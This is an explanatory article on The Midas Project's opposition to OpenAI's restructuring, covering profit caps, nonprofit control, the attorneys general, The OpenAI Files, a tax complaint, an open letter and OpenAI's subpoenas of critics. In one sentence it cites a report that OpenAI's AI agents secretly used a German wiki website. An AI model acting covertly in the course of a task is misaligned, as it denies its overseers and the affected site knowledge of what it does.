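# The Midas Project's opposition to OpenAI's for-profit restructuring, 2024–2025

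## The Midas Project and the restructuring it opposed

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. From 2019 the nonprofit controlled a business that raised money from investors, whose profits were capped. Anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. In December 2024 OpenAI published a plan to end the nonprofit's control and issue ordinary shares. Former employees, law professors, California charities and the co-founder Elon Musk opposed it. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group with one employee, also opposed the plan. It co-published a critical report, filed a complaint with the US tax authority and helped organise an open letter that more than 10,000 people signed. Meanwhile, the attorneys general of California and Delaware were looking into the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control, but it still planned to remove the profit cap. It completed the restructuring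 on 28 October 2025.

### A one-person watchdog

Tyler Johnston started The Midas Project in early 2024. He had worked at The Humane League and the Good Food Institute, two nonprofits concerned with farm animals and alternatives to meat, and he took his method from animal-welfare campaigns. Those campaigns had got nearly every large US food company to promise cage-free eggs by targeting one company at a time and telling its customers how the hens lived. In a June 2024 launch post, The Midas Project proposed to pick an AI company that lagged behind the industry's own safety practices, publicly ask it to catch up, and keep asking. Johnston thought regulation was the most promising way to address AI risk but was coming too slowly.

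The first target was Cognition, a startup that had published no safety policy and whose product, Devin, writes and runs code on its own. Johnston picked it partly because it was too small to ignore a campaign. He planned to leave the biggest developers until the group had more supporters, though he mentioned "other work" already under way on OpenAI. One reader of the post doubted that AI companies care much about public image and suggested that working through regulators, investors and employees would be more effective. Johnston defended his approach, but the group later often addressed regulators in its work on OpenAI.

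In late 2024 The Midas Project applied for another $119,000 in funding. In the application, Johnston said the group had spent less than $25,000 and had about $50,000 in the bank or in pending grants, including $31,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, its largest institutional grant. The group had co-led a petition against OpenAI over what he called the "slow abandonment of their original safety and nonprofit mission". It had also campaigned against Cognition, which responded by releasing an acceptable-use policy, though Johnston did not think the campaign had been strong enough so far. He acknowledged that the group had no strong record of changing what companies do, and that some funders found its work too adversarial to support.

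According to The Midas Project's home page, *Holding The Hyperscalers Accountable*, most people who take part in its campaigns are unpaid volunteers. The group's donations page rules out direct contributions from the companies it monitors and from their leaders. The group still has a point of view, as in 2024 Johnston also sat on the board of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI. He was still the sole employee in August 2025, when a man came to his door with legal papers, according to The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. He still speaks for the group, and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, quoted him calling for laws that would make companies disclose such incidents.

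In the winter of 2024–25 Johnston set up an online form that let anyone write to the two attorneys general about OpenAI. Both are elected, and he had found almost no earlier grassroots campaigns aimed at such offices, so he guessed that a batch of polite letters might count for more there than in Congress. He hoped scrutiny would change "the value and nature of the eventual deal", but did not expect the restructuring to be blocked. That modest aim is probably a fairer measure of the group than whether the restructuring went ahead.

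### Who controlled OpenAI, and who got paid

The nonprofit OpenAI, Inc. incorporated in Delaware in December 2015. Its founding certificate irrevocably dedicated its property to its charitable purposes and barred the use of any of it to enrich a private person. OpenAI (2024) says it raised about $137 million in cash donations in its early days, less than a third of it from Musk. The nonprofit's legal purpose, which everyone involved calls the mission, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI describes AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

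Building AGI is only one way for OpenAI to pursue its mission. In its Charter, a public statement of principles, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first, and to start helping it. An ordinary company could hardly make that promise to its shareholders.

By 2019 OpenAI had concluded that it needed something like $10 billion, far more than donors would give. OpenAI (2019) therefore set up a subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which could take investors' money under what it called a "capped-profit" arrangement. Profits were to flow in a fixed order:

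- Investors and employees came first, each up to a profit cap that OpenAI negotiated with them individually. For the first round of investors the cap was 100 times the sum invested, so a stake of $10 million could return at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected lower multiples in later rounds.
- Everything above the caps went to the nonprofit.

In practice, the nonprofit's claim on OpenAI's profits ranked far behind those of investors. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a filing by opponents of the restructuring, gives figures from press reports for Microsoft's $10 billion investment. Microsoft would take up to 75 percent of profits until it recovered its money, then 49 percent until it reached a cap of $92 billion. During that second stage, the nonprofit would get 2 percent. These numbers are approximate because OpenAI has not published the details of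 its caps, but they show that the nonprofit's claim was worth rather little if OpenAI became a very successful company, and an enormous amount if AGI earned what the founders thought it might. Any judgement of whether the nonprofit later got a fair price depends heavily on how likely one thinks the second outcome is.

The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and investors and employees signed papers accepting that the Charter came first, even at the expense of their financial stakes. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial interest, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate that the nonprofit's principal beneficiary "is humanity, not OpenAI investors", and that the nonprofit would govern any AGI. Not For Private Gain (2025), a group of legal scholars,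 AI researchers and former OpenAI staff, later based much of its case on that testimony. The group reads the law as allowing the directors to weigh investors' interests whenever that helped the mission, but never in ways that harmed it.

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Altman, but he returned within days with the help of Microsoft and of employees whose shares were at stake. Obsolete, a newsletter on the AI industry, reported that investors then began to demand that OpenAI remove its nonprofit control. Both sides of the restructuring dispute could find support in the episode, since the nonprofit had legal control but could not enforce its most important decision.

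### What a public benefit corporation changes

The December 2024 plan would have turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a type of for-profit company. Under Delaware law, a PBC's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct affects, and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. The mission would no longer have outranked profit, and directors would have weighed it against the other interests.

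Enforcement also changes, because only shareholders with a substantial stake can sue over how the directors strike the balance, and the directors owe no duty to the public at large. The form also doesn't limit what an investor can earn, as Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* points out.

OpenAI described the PBC as a structure that requires a company to balance these interests. The California petitioners replied that a requirement no member of the public can enforce is only a permission. The statute seems to support them on enforcement. The permission is still useful because it protects directors from shareholder suits when they give up profit for safety. OpenAI's rival Anthropic is also a PBC.

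A nonprofit can also oversee a PBC and appoint its directors. So the restructuring involved three separate questions, which critics and reporters often confused: what legal form the business takes, who controls it, and whether investors' profits are capped.

### Why two attorneys general had a say

The law treats a charity's property as held in trust for its stated purpose. Because a charity has no owners who could sue its directors, the state attorney general represents the public it is meant to benefit. Delaware's attorney general had authority over OpenAI's nonprofit because it incorporated there, and California's did because its headquarters, activities and assets are there. The Markup (2025) reported that the California office wrote to OpenAI on 6 December 2024, three weeks before OpenAI published its plan, to ask about the restructuring, the transfer of assets and their value.

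California law holds a charity quite tightly to its stated purpose. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger*, a 1977 case that the petitioners cite, a California appeals court would not let a charity that had long run a hospital spend its assets on medical clinics instead, even though clinics are also a good cause. The ruling poses a problem for a plan under which a nonprofit founded to make AGI go well would turn to health care, education and science. The conversion of nonprofit health providers into for-profit companies in the 1990s provides a precedent on price, because California regulators required new independent foundations endowed with the full value of what the charities gave up.

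Time also favoured the two offices. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre on nonprofit law at UCLA, told Obsolete that California sets its attorney general no deadline for a decision. OpenAI did have one. It stood to lose $20 billion of a $40 billion funding round if it had not converted by the end of 2025. Her colleague Michael Dorff saw only two routes by which anyone could enforce the mission, action by an attorney general or Musk's lawsuit, and he did not expect a verdict in the lawsuit that year. (Dorff was no neutral here, having signed Not For Private Gain's letter.)

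The attorneys general also had a stake in whether the nonprofit kept control, because their authority over the business runs only through the nonprofit. If the nonprofit had become an ordinary minority shareholder, they would still have overseen a rich foundation but lost their authority over the company developing the technology.

### From the first plan to completion

On 27 December 2024, OpenAI proposed that a new public benefit corporation (PBC) run the business on its own. The nonprofit would receive shares and hire staff for charitable work. OpenAI's stated reason was that investors wanted conventional shares in return for the amount of capital it needed.

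On 5 May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the business, reversing its earlier position. The business would still become a PBC, and everyone would hold ordinary stock instead of capped shares. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, attributed the decision to input from "civic leaders" and talks with the two attorneys general.

| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Plan of May 2025 |
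|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | Nonprofit's board | The PBC's own board | Nonprofit |
| Mission and profit | Mission first | Balanced | Balanced |
| Investors' profits | Capped | Ordinary shares; caps not mentioned | Ordinary stock, no caps |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | Everything above the caps | Shares, at a valuation by independent advisers | A large shareholding |

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025 with a recapitalization that replaced capped profit shares with ordinary stock. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), the attorneys general obtained 20 concessions before agreeing not to object.

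### The other opponents

The Midas Project joined opposition that larger organisations had started. Public Citizen, a consumer-advocacy group, sent its third letter to California's attorney general in 2024, arguing in *California’s Attorney General Must Investigate OpenAI’s Non-Profit Status and Valuation* that the for-profit side effectively controlled the nonprofit. Meta, a competitor, also wrote to the attorney general in December 2024, according to the *List of petitions against OpenAI's for-profit move*. Musk sued, and in February 2025 he and other investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. Twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief supporting his case.

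Two efforts in April 2025 matter most for what followed. On 9 April a coalition led by the San Francisco Foundation and the nonprofit LatinoProsperity petitioned California's attorney general to go to court. It had first written to him in January. The coalition had about 60 members, according to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025). It later went by EyesOnOpenAI, and in August 2025 Encode, an AI policy group, listed LatinoProsperity's chief executive, Orson Aguilar, as the coalition's co-chair. Two weeks after the petition, Not For Private Gain published an open letter to both attorneys general. Its more than 30 signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and former OpenAI employees.

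The two documents overlap but propose different remedies. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, described the difference as one between money and control. The petitioners wanted the charitable assets fully valued, at no less than Musk's bid, and transferred to charities independent of OpenAI. Not For Private Gain argued that the nonprofit should keep control of the business, because no sum of money would let it pursue its mission as well as control of a leading AI company did. It also called for a stronger nonprofit board. Goldman's contrast is a little too neat, since the petitioners also called the loss of control a breach of charitable trust.

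Neither The Midas Project nor Johnston signed Not For Private Gain's April letter, and the California coalition produced the petition. The nearest link is The Tech Oversight Project, which signed the letter and later issued The OpenAI Files jointly with The Midas Project on 18 June 2025, as announced in its press release, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025). By the time OpenAI changed course on control in May, The Midas Project had co-led one petition and built a form for writing to the attorneys general. Its two best-known efforts, The OpenAI Files and the August open letter, came afterwards, so they could not have contributed to that reversal. Any effect they had must have been on the terms that OpenAI and the two states settled between June and October.

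## The Midas Project's case against the restructuring

By the time The Midas Project made its main case, OpenAI had promised to keep the nonprofit in control, so the group had to show that this promise was not enough. It mainly argued that OpenAI owed the public a legal duty and that investors were in effect paying to have that duty removed. It made this argument in The OpenAI Files in June 2025, a complaint to the US tax authority in July, and an open letter to OpenAI on 4 August.

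### A legal duty to the public

"OpenAI's nonprofit structure creates a fiduciary duty to humanity," Johnston said in the press release he issued with The Tech Oversight Project. A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in someone else's interests. He told readers of The OpenAI Files that OpenAI owed this duty to each of them, and that they might lose "a slice of the future" through the restructuring.

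In 2017 Altman said that OpenAI was a nonprofit because it never wanted to make decisions to benefit shareholders, a remark that Not For Private Gain later quoted. The Midas Project argued that the public also had a financial stake. If OpenAI built AI that could do most paid work, profits above the caps might be a sizeable share of the world's income, and they would belong to a charity that exists to benefit everyone. Removing the caps would move that money to investors. OpenAI had acknowledged that investors made funding conditional on such changes, which the group considered the same pressure the 2019 structure was supposed to resist.

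Johnston overstates the public's legal rights. The directors owe their duty to the charity's purpose, and ordinary members of the public can't enforce that duty or collect a share of OpenAI's profits. OpenAI also planned to give the nonprofit a large shareholding in exchange for removing the caps, so the public would lose money only if the shares were worth less than the claim the nonprofit gave up.

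His claim that the restructuring would weaken the duty was better supported. In a follow-up letter in May 2025, Not For Private Gain pointed out that the directors of the new public benefit corporation (PBC) would have no overriding duty to the mission, even if the nonprofit appointed them.

### The OpenAI Files

Field reports in *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works* that Johnston had collected public information about OpenAI for about a year and spent a month turning it into a report. The result, *The OpenAI Files* (2025), is a website of more than 50 pages that draws on over 200 sources, including corporate disclosures, lawsuits, open letters and press articles. Johnston called it an "archival project" that left readers to draw their own conclusions, but the two groups also gave theirs, describing the restructuring as "the final unmasking" of OpenAI.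 They state that they took no money or help from Musk or any of OpenAI's competitors.

The report covers four areas: the restructuring, Altman's integrity, transparency and safety, and conflicts of interest.

The two groups argued that OpenAI was presenting itself as keeping nonprofit control while leaving the nonprofit's board without the authority to hold the business to its mission. They also pointed out that OpenAI had changed its profit cap without announcing it, so that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. At that rate, the cap would double in under four years and grow almost 1,500-fold in forty. This is good evidence that OpenAI quietly loosened its promises, but it also weakens the financial argument against removing the cap. If the cap was going to rise that fast anyway, removing it cost the public less than the original 100-fold limit suggests, unless very large profits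 arrived within the first decade or so.

**Altman's integrity.** The groups claim that senior employees tried to remove Altman at each of the three major companies he has run. They cite reports that employees of his first startup, Loopt, twice asked its board to dismiss him for "deceptive and chaotic" behaviour, and that the startup investor Y Combinator later forced him out. Y Combinator's co-founder Paul Graham has denied that the firm fired Altman, and says it only asked him to choose between running it and running OpenAI. The groups also allege that Altman misled OpenAI's directors, for example by falsely saying that the legal team had approved an exemption from a safety process and that one director wanted a colleague off the board.

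**Transparency and safety.** OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements that barred them for life from criticising the company, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said he had not known about this threat, but he had signed documents that let OpenAI take the shares back. OpenAI dropped the terms after Vox reported on them in May 2024. The groups also say that OpenAI cut the time and resources for safety testing to meet product deadlines. They quote Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling very advanced AI until 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

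**Conflicts of interest.** OpenAI counts a director as independent if the director owns no OpenAI equity. The groups object that a director who owns none can still gain through another company that does business with OpenAI. Altman is their main example. By their account he owned 7.5 percent of Reddit, and his net worth rose by $50 million when Reddit announced a partnership with OpenAI. He had also invested in Rain AI, a chip startup from which OpenAI signed a letter of intent to buy $51 million of chips. The groups noted that OpenAI had not announced that any director would sit out the decision on the restructuring. (That isn't proof that nobody did.)

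Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, pointed out that much of this material had already appeared in the press, and traced some of the most damaging quotations to their sources. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, told staff that she was not comfortable with Altman leading them to AGI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, said Altman should not have "the finger on the button". Both remarks come from an Atlantic article by the journalist Karen Hao. A charge of "psychological abuse" from Dario and Daniela Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020, comes from Hao's book *Empire of AI*. Several of the harshest quotations therefore come from one reporter's work, and the Amodeis now run a competitor, Anthropic. However, The Washington Post had separately reported similar complaints from senior employees in December 2023.

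Sutskever's later deposition for Musk's lawsuit supported part of this. He confirmed that in 2023 he had believed Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying". He also testified that he had learned from Murati of one case in which Altman set two executives against each other, so at least some of what Sutskever told the board was second-hand.

The claims about OpenAI's structure are better supported, because OpenAI's own announcements establish most of them. The groups compare its 2019 statement that it was committed to the mission "legally and personally" with its December 2024 description of a PBC as a company that balances several interests. The 2024 description predates OpenAI's reversal on nonprofit control, but the comparison still holds because the May 2025 plan kept the same duty to balance. Altman's signature on the documents about employees' shares is also a matter of record. The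 weakest material is the groups' reconstruction of Altman's investments and OpenAI's corporate structure, which Field calls their "best guess".

It seems to us outsiders are entitled to ask why a dispute over corporate form needs a file on one man's character.

Few people can enforce a public benefit corporation's duty to its stated public benefit, so much depends on whether its leaders keep promises that nobody can enforce. OpenAI's record on voluntary commitments is therefore directly relevant, and the report made that record easy for officials to consult while they were still deciding what to accept. The episodes from Altman's earlier companies are much less relevant.

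The groups proposed reforms in responsible governance, ethical leadership and shared benefits. They wanted OpenAI to keep the profit caps, keep the mission legally ahead of profit, vet its leaders for integrity and conflicts of interest, and accept oversight strong enough to hold it to past commitments. They wrote that OpenAI "could one day meet those standards" if it made serious changes. OpenAI declined to comment to Field and did not respond to Nolan.

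### The tax complaint

In July 2025, The Midas Project took the evidence on conflicts of interest to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which decides whether a charity keeps its federal tax exemption. Fortune (2024) had quoted Luís Calderón Gómez, a tax-policy scholar at Yeshiva University, saying that OpenAI should worry more about the conversion than about Musk's lawsuit, because the conversion exposed it to government scrutiny.

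US law exempts a charity from tax as long as it serves the public. Its earnings may not enrich insiders such as directors and officers, and any benefit to other private parties must be incidental to its charitable work. A charity may still do business with a director's company at a fair price. If an insider receives more than fair value, the IRS can tax that person 25 percent of the excess, and another 200 percent if the person does not correct the transaction in time. In serious cases, the IRS can revoke the charity's exemption. A charity can defend a deal more easily if directors with no stake in it compared it with similar deals, approved it and recorded their reasons.

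In a statement quoted in The Shib Daily's *OpenAI Faces IRS Heat*, the group said it had documented "rife conflicts of interest" and "even potential misuse of charitable funds". The complaint concerned several members of the nonprofit's board:

- Altman could profit from OpenAI's deals with companies in which he had invested.
- Bret Taylor, the chair, co-founded Sierra, which resells OpenAI's models to businesses.
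- Adam D'Angelo is chief executive of Quora, an OpenAI customer.
- Adebayo Ogunlesi's firm owns data centers that are gaining value from demand for AI, according to TipRanks, a financial-news site.

Of these ties, Altman's is the most serious, because he runs OpenAI and can influence which deals it makes. Sierra's business depends partly on the terms OpenAI offers. But Quora is only one of many customers, and Ogunlesi's data centers would benefit from the growth of AI whatever OpenAI's board decided.

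None of these ties is itself a violation. The IRS would need to find a particular transaction in which an insider received too much, and the publicly reported allegations mostly describe opportunities for such transactions. Johnston's explanation of the complaint was also broader than the tax rule. According to TechStory, he said OpenAI had not been fully transparent with the public and had admitted making restructuring decisions on behalf of investors. Those are reasonable grounds for asking the government to investigate, but they don't show that anyone received an improper benefit.

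OpenAI replied that Altman holds no equity in the company, which addresses the suggestion that he owned a direct stake. But the main allegation was about his stakes in other companies, which could rise in value because of OpenAI's decisions.

No result of the complaint is public. Federal law restricts what the IRS can disclose about any taxpayer, so its silence doesn't indicate whether it investigated.

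Congress took up similar conflicts in 2026. On 8 May the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman as part of an investigation into whether money from nonprofits was inflating the value of startups in which the nonprofits' leaders had a stake. The committee's chairman, James Comer, relied on press reports and disclosures in the litigation over OpenAI's nonprofit status, and did not mention The Midas Project or its complaint.

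Comer's main example was Helion, a nuclear-fusion company in which Altman had invested $375 million in 2021. Altman had reportedly proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of roughly $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation. Some OpenAI employees reportedly avoided an internal chat channel about the proposal because they worried their messages might end up in court. Comer also noted that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, held stakes in two startups that Altman had backed and in Altman's family fund.

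The committee asked for a briefing on the audit committee that OpenAI's board had created to review such conflicts, and for documents about that committee and OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies going back to 2015. It set a deadline of 22 May and made no finding against Altman in the letter. But The OpenAI Files had already listed Helion among Altman's overlapping investments, and the proposal is a much more specific example than the ties in the tax complaint because it is a named deal, with a price, between OpenAI and a company its chief executive partly owned.

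### Seven questions for OpenAI

The open letter of 4 August 2025 asked for less than the earlier documents. It called on OpenAI to explain how the restructuring would affect its legal commitments. The Midas Project organised it with Not For Private Gain's lead authors and EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition behind the California petition. Johnston said the organisers were trying to take OpenAI's leaders at their word, and that it was time for them to "show the receipts".

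More than 100 prominent people and organisations signed at the start, according to Encode (2025). They included four Nobel laureates, among them Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Oliver Hart, as well as the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and the actor Stephen Fry. Nine former members of OpenAI's team also signed, including Helen Toner, who had been on the board that fired Altman. The total later passed 10,000.

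The signatories addressed OpenAI as the "legal beneficiaries of your charitable mission", in a passage quoted by Al-Sibai, in *Top AI Experts Concerned That OpenAI Has Betrayed Humankind*. They complained that OpenAI was "sitting on both sides of the table in a closed boardroom". The nonprofit was giving up rights that the business and its investors wanted removed, and it controlled that business, so nobody at the table represented only the public. Their seven questions were, in substance:

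1. Will OpenAI still have a legal duty to put its charitable mission ahead of profit?
2. Will the nonprofit keep full control of the business?
3. Do the nonprofit's directors have a financial interest in the new structure?
4. Will OpenAI keep the profit caps and its commitment to use profits above them for humanity's benefit?
5. Will OpenAI sell AGI commercially, instead of leaving it under the nonprofit's control?
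6. Will OpenAI stand by its Charter, including the promise to help a rival that is close to AGI?
7. Will OpenAI publish the operating agreement of its for-profit subsidiary, along with any estimates of the profits above the caps?

The seventh request was probably the most useful. An operating agreement sets out who controls a company of this type and how it divides its profits, so outsiders could have used it to check OpenAI's answers on control and the caps. Estimates of the excess profits would have helped them judge whether the nonprofit's new shares were a fair exchange.

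The question about AGI was also urgent because OpenAI was renegotiating its agreement with Microsoft. Encode warned that the new terms could give commercial interests control over AGI that the existing deal left to the nonprofit. Not For Private Gain had already concluded in May that AGI would not belong to the nonprofit by default under the revised plan. It had listed the future of the Charter promise as unknown.

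OpenAI did not publicly answer the questions in the days after the letter appeared. Some answers came in October, with the terms the two attorneys general accepted.

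## OpenAI's case and its subpoenas to critics

OpenAI had given its reasons for the restructuring well before the August letter, in two announcements and a filing by its lawyers. It argued that its mission depends on staying among the leading AI developers, and that investors would not fund this if their profits were capped. It also argued that a nonprofit with a large shareholding could do more good than one with a distant claim on profits.

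### Why OpenAI wanted ordinary stock

OpenAI's 2019 estimate of $10 billion was long out of date by May 2025, when Altman told employees that making its services available to everyone would take hundreds of billions of dollars, and perhaps eventually trillions. OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that Google had committed to spending $75 billion on AI and that Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion in 2025.

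Investors could buy uncapped shares in those competitors, so they had little reason to accept a cap at OpenAI. Altman made roughly this point when he wrote that the capped structure had suited a world with "one dominant AGI effort" but not a world with many. OpenAI's lawyers warned that if it couldn't raise enough money, a few companies with no charitable mission might end up controlling AGI.

That warning is the strongest part of OpenAI's case, because a nonprofit that controls a second-rate AI company has little influence over how AGI turns out. Not For Private Gain relied on a similar premise when it argued that control of a leading company was worth more to the mission than any sum of money. But OpenAI's promise in its Charter to help a rival shows that the mission doesn't always require OpenAI to be ahead.

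In December 2024, OpenAI also wrote that under the old structure the nonprofit could not "easily do more than control the for-profit". The nonprofit's main financial claim might not pay out for decades, if ever. Shares would have value much sooner, and OpenAI expected them to pay for work in health, education and science.

By then OpenAI had also accepted money on the condition that it would restructure. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, committed up to $40 billion in March 2025. According to SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*, the second payment would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of 2025, or in some circumstances early 2026, and $10 billion otherwise. A waterfall is the order in which a company pays out its profits, so SoftBank's published condition did not require the nonprofit to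 give up control.

Investors in the earlier fall 2024 round had obtained a similar commitment. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* put the total investors might have reclaimed at $26.6 billion, although SoftBank's terms describe a smaller second payment rather than a refund. When OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, Palazzolo, Mascarenhas and Efrati reported that OpenAI believed ordinary stock in a PBC would still satisfy the investors. SoftBank's finance chief seemed to agree, telling analysts that "nothing has really changed".

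SoftBank made the final payment on its investment in OpenAI on 26 December 2025, two months after the recapitalization, according to its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). In February 2026 it agreed to invest another $30 billion, according to its *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026).

This is good evidence that investors would buy ordinary stock in OpenAI on a very large scale, but weaker evidence that they would have refused anything else. OpenAI negotiated the conditions itself, then cited them to the attorneys general as a reason to allow the restructuring.

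### The letter to California's attorney general

On 15 May 2025 OpenAI's outside lawyers, Ann O'Leary and William Savitt, answered the California coalition's April petition in a 13-page letter to the attorney general, Rob Bonta. The letter, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), is OpenAI's most detailed defence of the restructuring.

The lawyers wrote that the PBC would have the same mission as the nonprofit and operate under its control. The nonprofit alone would appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them at any time for any reason. The PBC would also need the nonprofit's consent to change the mission or sell the company. The power to remove directors was new, and Not For Private Gain had just recommended it.

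In the next paragraph, however, the lawyers acknowledged that those directors would have the usual duty of PBC directors to balance the mission against other interests. The nonprofit could fire directors who neglected the mission, but a director who gave real weight to profit would be doing what the law requires.

OpenAI's lawyers wrote in the letter that many potential investors had declined because OpenAI did not offer "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests". Obsolete, which obtained the letter, read this as an admission that OpenAI's unusual governance had put investors off. But the lawyers blamed the type of share and did not mention nonprofit oversight as a deterrent, although earlier press reports had. If the shares were the problem, OpenAI could have changed them without changing the directors' duty to put the mission first.

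Obsolete saw a contradiction between the letter's claim that some investors had declined to invest and a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's October 2024 funding round had attracted more money than it could accept. Both could be true, since many investors can turn down a deal that others want, and those who did invest had a promise that the structure would change. The letter doesn't name any investor who declined or give a figure for the money OpenAI lost.

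The lawyers wrote that in 2019 the nonprofit had transferred certain assets to the new subsidiary at a fair price set by an independent valuation. In return, it received a capped stake of its own, on top of its claim to profits above the caps. It would now exchange both for shares in the PBC and have "access to" the PBC's technology, staff and cash. Obsolete inferred that the nonprofit would hold little more than a licence to the technology, much as a commercial partner does.

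The letter includes no valuation of either side of this exchange. The petitioners had asked for a proper valuation, and the lawyers replied that the request assumed a change of control that was no longer going to happen. That addresses only part of the problem, because a charity that swaps a claim on potentially enormous profits for ordinary shares needs to know what both are worth, whoever is in control. Altman had at least promised that independent financial advisers would support the size of the shareholding.

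Some of the lawyers' other points were stronger. The petitioners had compared the restructuring to the health-care conversions of the 1990s. The lawyers pointed out that OpenAI's nonprofit would remain a nonprofit, and that California had acted in those cases under a statute specific to health facilities. They also compared OpenAI to Mozilla, a nonprofit that controls the company behind the Firefox browser. Mozilla is a fair example of a charity running a business, but the Mozilla Foundation owns all of its company and has no outside shareholders to satisfy. The lawyers denied any tax violation and quoted Bonta's office as saying that such questions were for the Internal Revenue Service. The Midas Project took its complaint to the IRS two months later.

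They were less fair when they accused the petitioners of misconceptions about OpenAI's plans. The petition said OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of its core work, which was true when the coalition wrote the petition in April.

Musk's name appears nearly twenty times in the letter. The lawyers wrote that OpenAI's most powerful detractors, many of whom would profit if it failed, "have sponsored a false narrative", and that the petitioners' legal positions "echo those of OpenAI's competitors". They praised the coalition members' work and did not directly accuse the coalition of working for Musk, but Orson Aguilar, one of its leaders, took the letter to imply that it did. In response, Not For Private Gain denied receiving money from Musk or any other competitor.

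### Whether the old caps had to go

New investors might well have refused shares with capped returns, but earlier investors had already put in their money on those terms. Lifting the earlier investors' caps raised no new money by itself, so OpenAI could in principle have kept those caps and sold uncapped stock only to new investors.

The change was also worth most to OpenAI's existing investors. According to a column in Advisor Perspectives (2025), SoftBank had invested so late, and at such a high valuation, that it was unlikely to make 100 times its money, or $3 trillion on $30 billion. Early backers such as Khosla Ventures, Infosys and Peter Thiel stood to gain more, as did Microsoft. This comparison probably understates SoftBank's interest in the change, because a late investor's cap was likely to be lower than 100-fold.

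One answer is that a company with both capped and uncapped shares would have been even harder to understand. SoftBank's condition also covered how OpenAI divided all its profits, not just SoftBank's own shares. OpenAI's employees had capped interests too, and the May letter complains that competitors were luring researchers with lucrative pay. Existing investors also had contracts, and as of May 2025 OpenAI still needed Microsoft to agree to the restructuring.

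Obsolete predicted that investors would accept continued nonprofit control in return for an end to the caps on their profits. This is probably the best explanation of why the caps were removed, but it depends on investors' bargaining power, not the cost of building AGI. If it's right, the nonprofit gave up its claim on very large profits partly to win the consent of the investors whose returns the caps were meant to limit.

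Altman's point about competition also does little to justify removing the caps. If many companies share the profits from AGI, OpenAI's investors are less likely to reach their caps, so keeping the caps would cost them little. The caps matter mainly if OpenAI earns far more than its rivals, which is also when the nonprofit's old claim to profits above the caps would have been worth most.

OpenAI did not discuss leaving the old caps in place in either announcement or in the May letter. It made a good case for offering new investors ordinary stock, but not for giving earlier investors better terms than they had agreed to.

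### The subpoenas

OpenAI's suspicions about Musk soon extended to The Midas Project. Musk had first sued OpenAI in early 2024. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring while his case continued because he had not shown he was likely to win, but she offered him an early trial, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI countersued the next month, accusing Musk of harassing it. Parties to a lawsuit can use subpoenas to demand documents from outsiders, and OpenAI sent subpoenas to groups that had opposed the restructuring.

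On 19 August 2025, fifteen days after the open letter appeared, a process server knocked on Johnston's door in Oklahoma. Johnston was away and eventually received two 15-page subpoenas by email, one addressed to him and one to The Midas Project. According to The Verge, OpenAI wanted to know who had funded the group, how much each donor had given, and when. OpenAI also wanted every document and message about its governance and structure, or any possible change to them.

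Since the group had spent more than a year on that subject, the second request covered much of its work. Johnston said it amounted to asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public the group had talked to about the restructuring. The OpenAI Files drew partly on confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees, and full compliance would have revealed who they were.

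OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). They included Encode and the San Francisco Foundation, which had co-led the April petition.

*OpenAI #15*, by the blogger thezvi, collected the public argument that followed in October. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said several organisations, "some of them suddenly newly formed like the Midas Project", had run campaigns backing Musk's opposition to the restructuring. OpenAI wanted to know who was funding them and whether they were coordinating with Musk. Kwon called subpoenas routine and said broad wording was standard because the lawyers on each side then negotiate what to hand over. O'Leary, who had signed the May letter, told reporters that the public should know whether the groups' backers "hold direct equity stakes in competitors",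 according to The Decoder.

Johnston replied that the group was 19 months old and had never spoken to Musk or taken his money. According to Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands*, he added that the group had once said Musk ran his AI company, xAI, so badly that OpenAI looked "saintly in comparison". As further evidence that Musk was not funding the group, he told The Verge that its tax filing showed income of less than $75,000 the previous year.

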